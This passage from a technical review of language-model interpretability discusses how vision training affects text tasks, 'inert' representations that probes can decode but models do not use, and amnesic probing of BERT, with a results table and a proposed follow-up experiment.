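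The versions mostly did equally well when Qin and colleagues asked directly whether a cat is an animal. The similarities between word vectors also correlated at 0.95 or higher in every pair. Qin and colleagues conclude that training on images left the knowledge of categories largely unchanged but helped the models apply it. Qwen 2.5-VL showed one of the clearest improvements, but Singh and colleagues found no benefit for counting shapes in the same model family, so the effect of training on images depends on the task.

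Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing to Generalize*, found an improvement on a text task unrelated to appearance. The models read long lists of who lives where and who likes which food, then named the city of the person who likes a given food. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 76.0% correctly, compared with 62.6% for the text-only Qwen3-8B. Experiments with a small model may explain why. After training on text alone, it found items by their position in the list, which failed on longer lists. Training on images, where objects have no fixed order, made it look items up by content instead.

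### Information that a model encodes but does not use

A probe can also find information that has no effect on a model's answers. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation inert if a probe can decode it but the model does not use it for the task. They arranged unrelated words in a grid and showed language models a long random walk through it, in which each word was next to the previous one. The models' vectors came to reflect the grid, with neighbouring words closer together.

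Open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters reliably continued the walk with a valid word when they could do so immediately. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, although their vectors reflected the grid about equally well. In a second task, the models saw examples of a rule, such as moving two steps down the grid, and applied it to a new word. The best accuracy on a 16-word grid was about 40%. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so they could learn the rule. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, the strongest models tested, did better when the words formed a line but failed on grids. Much stronger models have since replaced both.

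The words in the examples of the rule reflected the grid less accurately than the same words in the walk. Part of the problem may therefore be that the information did not reach the positions where the models needed it. The same could happen with code that draws shapes, because the retrieval probe averages the vectors of the whole program, while the model starts its answer from the last position, the one that self-distillation trained.

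To test whether a model uses information, researchers can remove it and see what changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT. They trained a linear classifier $W$ to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from its vector $h$. They then removed everything that the classifier could detect:

$$h' = \left(I - W^\top (WW^\top)^{-1} W\right) h, \qquad \text{so that } Wh' = 0.$$

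A new classifier may still be able to predict the property from other directions, so they repeated the procedure until classifiers did little better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the altered vectors. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last three columns give BERT's accuracy at predicting words.

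| Property | Accuracy of the probe | Intact vectors | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |

A probe can detect fairly accurately whether a word starts a phrase, but removing this information did not harm word prediction. Removing part-of-speech information harmed it greatly. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with the property's importance for predicting words.

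The method removes only what a linear classifier can find, and Elazar and colleagues altered only the last layer here, so BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. The result in the last row is also hard to interpret, because removing grammatical roles meant removing 738 of BERT's 768 directions, and removing that many at random did nearly as much damage.

A researcher could apply this test to a retrieval probe by removing from the text vectors the directions that the mapping uses, then checking whether the model's answers get worse. A mapping into a space of 1,536 dimensions may use up to 1,536 directions, so the researcher would have to remove only those that contribute most to retrieval. The task must also be one the model does well. Counting shapes from code would be a poor choice because the models fail at it, so any loss of accuracy would be hard to see.
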